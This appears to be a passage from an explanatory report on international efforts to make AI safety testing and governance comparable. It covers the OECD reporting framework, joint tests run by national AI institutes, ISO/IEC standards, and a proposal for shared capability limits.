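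These arguments support variety in methods much more than variety in terminology or reporting formats. Comparing two libraries that score replies differently can reveal mistakes, provided each score comes with the exact version and rules that produced it. Calling the same technology "AI" in one office and "SI" in another doesn't help anyone find a mistake. The benefits agency could reasonably use two graders and two risk lists, but it should keep one glossary and one format for its results.

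### Efforts to bring them together

The G7 has tried to get developers to answer the same questions. Its Hiroshima Process produced a code of conduct for advanced AI in 2023, and the OECD launched a voluntary reporting framework for the code in February 2025. The OECD says the framework aims to make measures against risk more transparent and comparable, and to spread good practice. Twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took part in the first round, and the OECD published their answers.

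The framework lets a buyer read several companies' accounts of their testing or security side by side, which is easier than searching through differently organised policies. But the companies write the answers themselves and may still use different tests and thresholds, so the framework doesn't make the safety of their models easier to compare. For example, if one company reports "extensive" testing for harmful advice and another reports 5,000 test conversations, their answers aren't comparable even though they answered the same question.

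National AI institutes have gone into more technical detail by running joint tests. Institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran a pilot in late 2024 on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model and found that small differences in method could change the results. A larger group then tested two models in ten languages with more than 6,000 translated prompts. They found that safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and that grades from models did not always match those from human reviewers. This is a good reason for the benefits agency to have speakers of each language check some of the grades.

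A third exercise, in 2025, covered agents, with one part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and another on hacking. The institutes focused on how to run such tests because methods for agents were still new. These exercises have produced practical lessons about translation, grading and test settings, but no system in which countries accept each other's safety tests, as they often do for electrical goods. A supplier with a good result from one institute may therefore have to go through a similar test elsewhere.

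ISO and IEC have produced the most formal results. In 2022 they published ISO/IEC 22989, a standard vocabulary for AI. In 2023 they added risk management guidance and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that companies can be certified against. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the organisations that audit and certify those companies, which should make certificates from different auditors more consistent. Together, the standards give companies in many countries a common way to describe and check how they manage AI.

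The vocabulary is voluntary, and the US government renamed the technology anyway. Under ISO/IEC 42001, each company sets its own risk criteria, so a buyer still has to ask a certified company for its limits and test results.

Smaller projects are trying to make datasets and software compatible. Researchers from MIT and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have mapped over 1,000 governance documents to shared categories so that users can search for the risks each one covers (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026). OpenGuardrails, which joined the OECD's catalogue in November 2026, is a common protocol that lets an organisation connect filters from different suppliers to all its models. It could save the benefits agency from rewriting its software whenever it changes filters. If few suppliers adopt the protocol, though, it will be one more option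 to evaluate.

Shared limits for the most capable models remain a proposal. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a post in which OpenAI called for common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They would judge whether a model had reached a limit partly by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. OpenAI argues that all developers need the same rule because a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. It has not specified where the first limit should be or what a developer would have to do to pass it.
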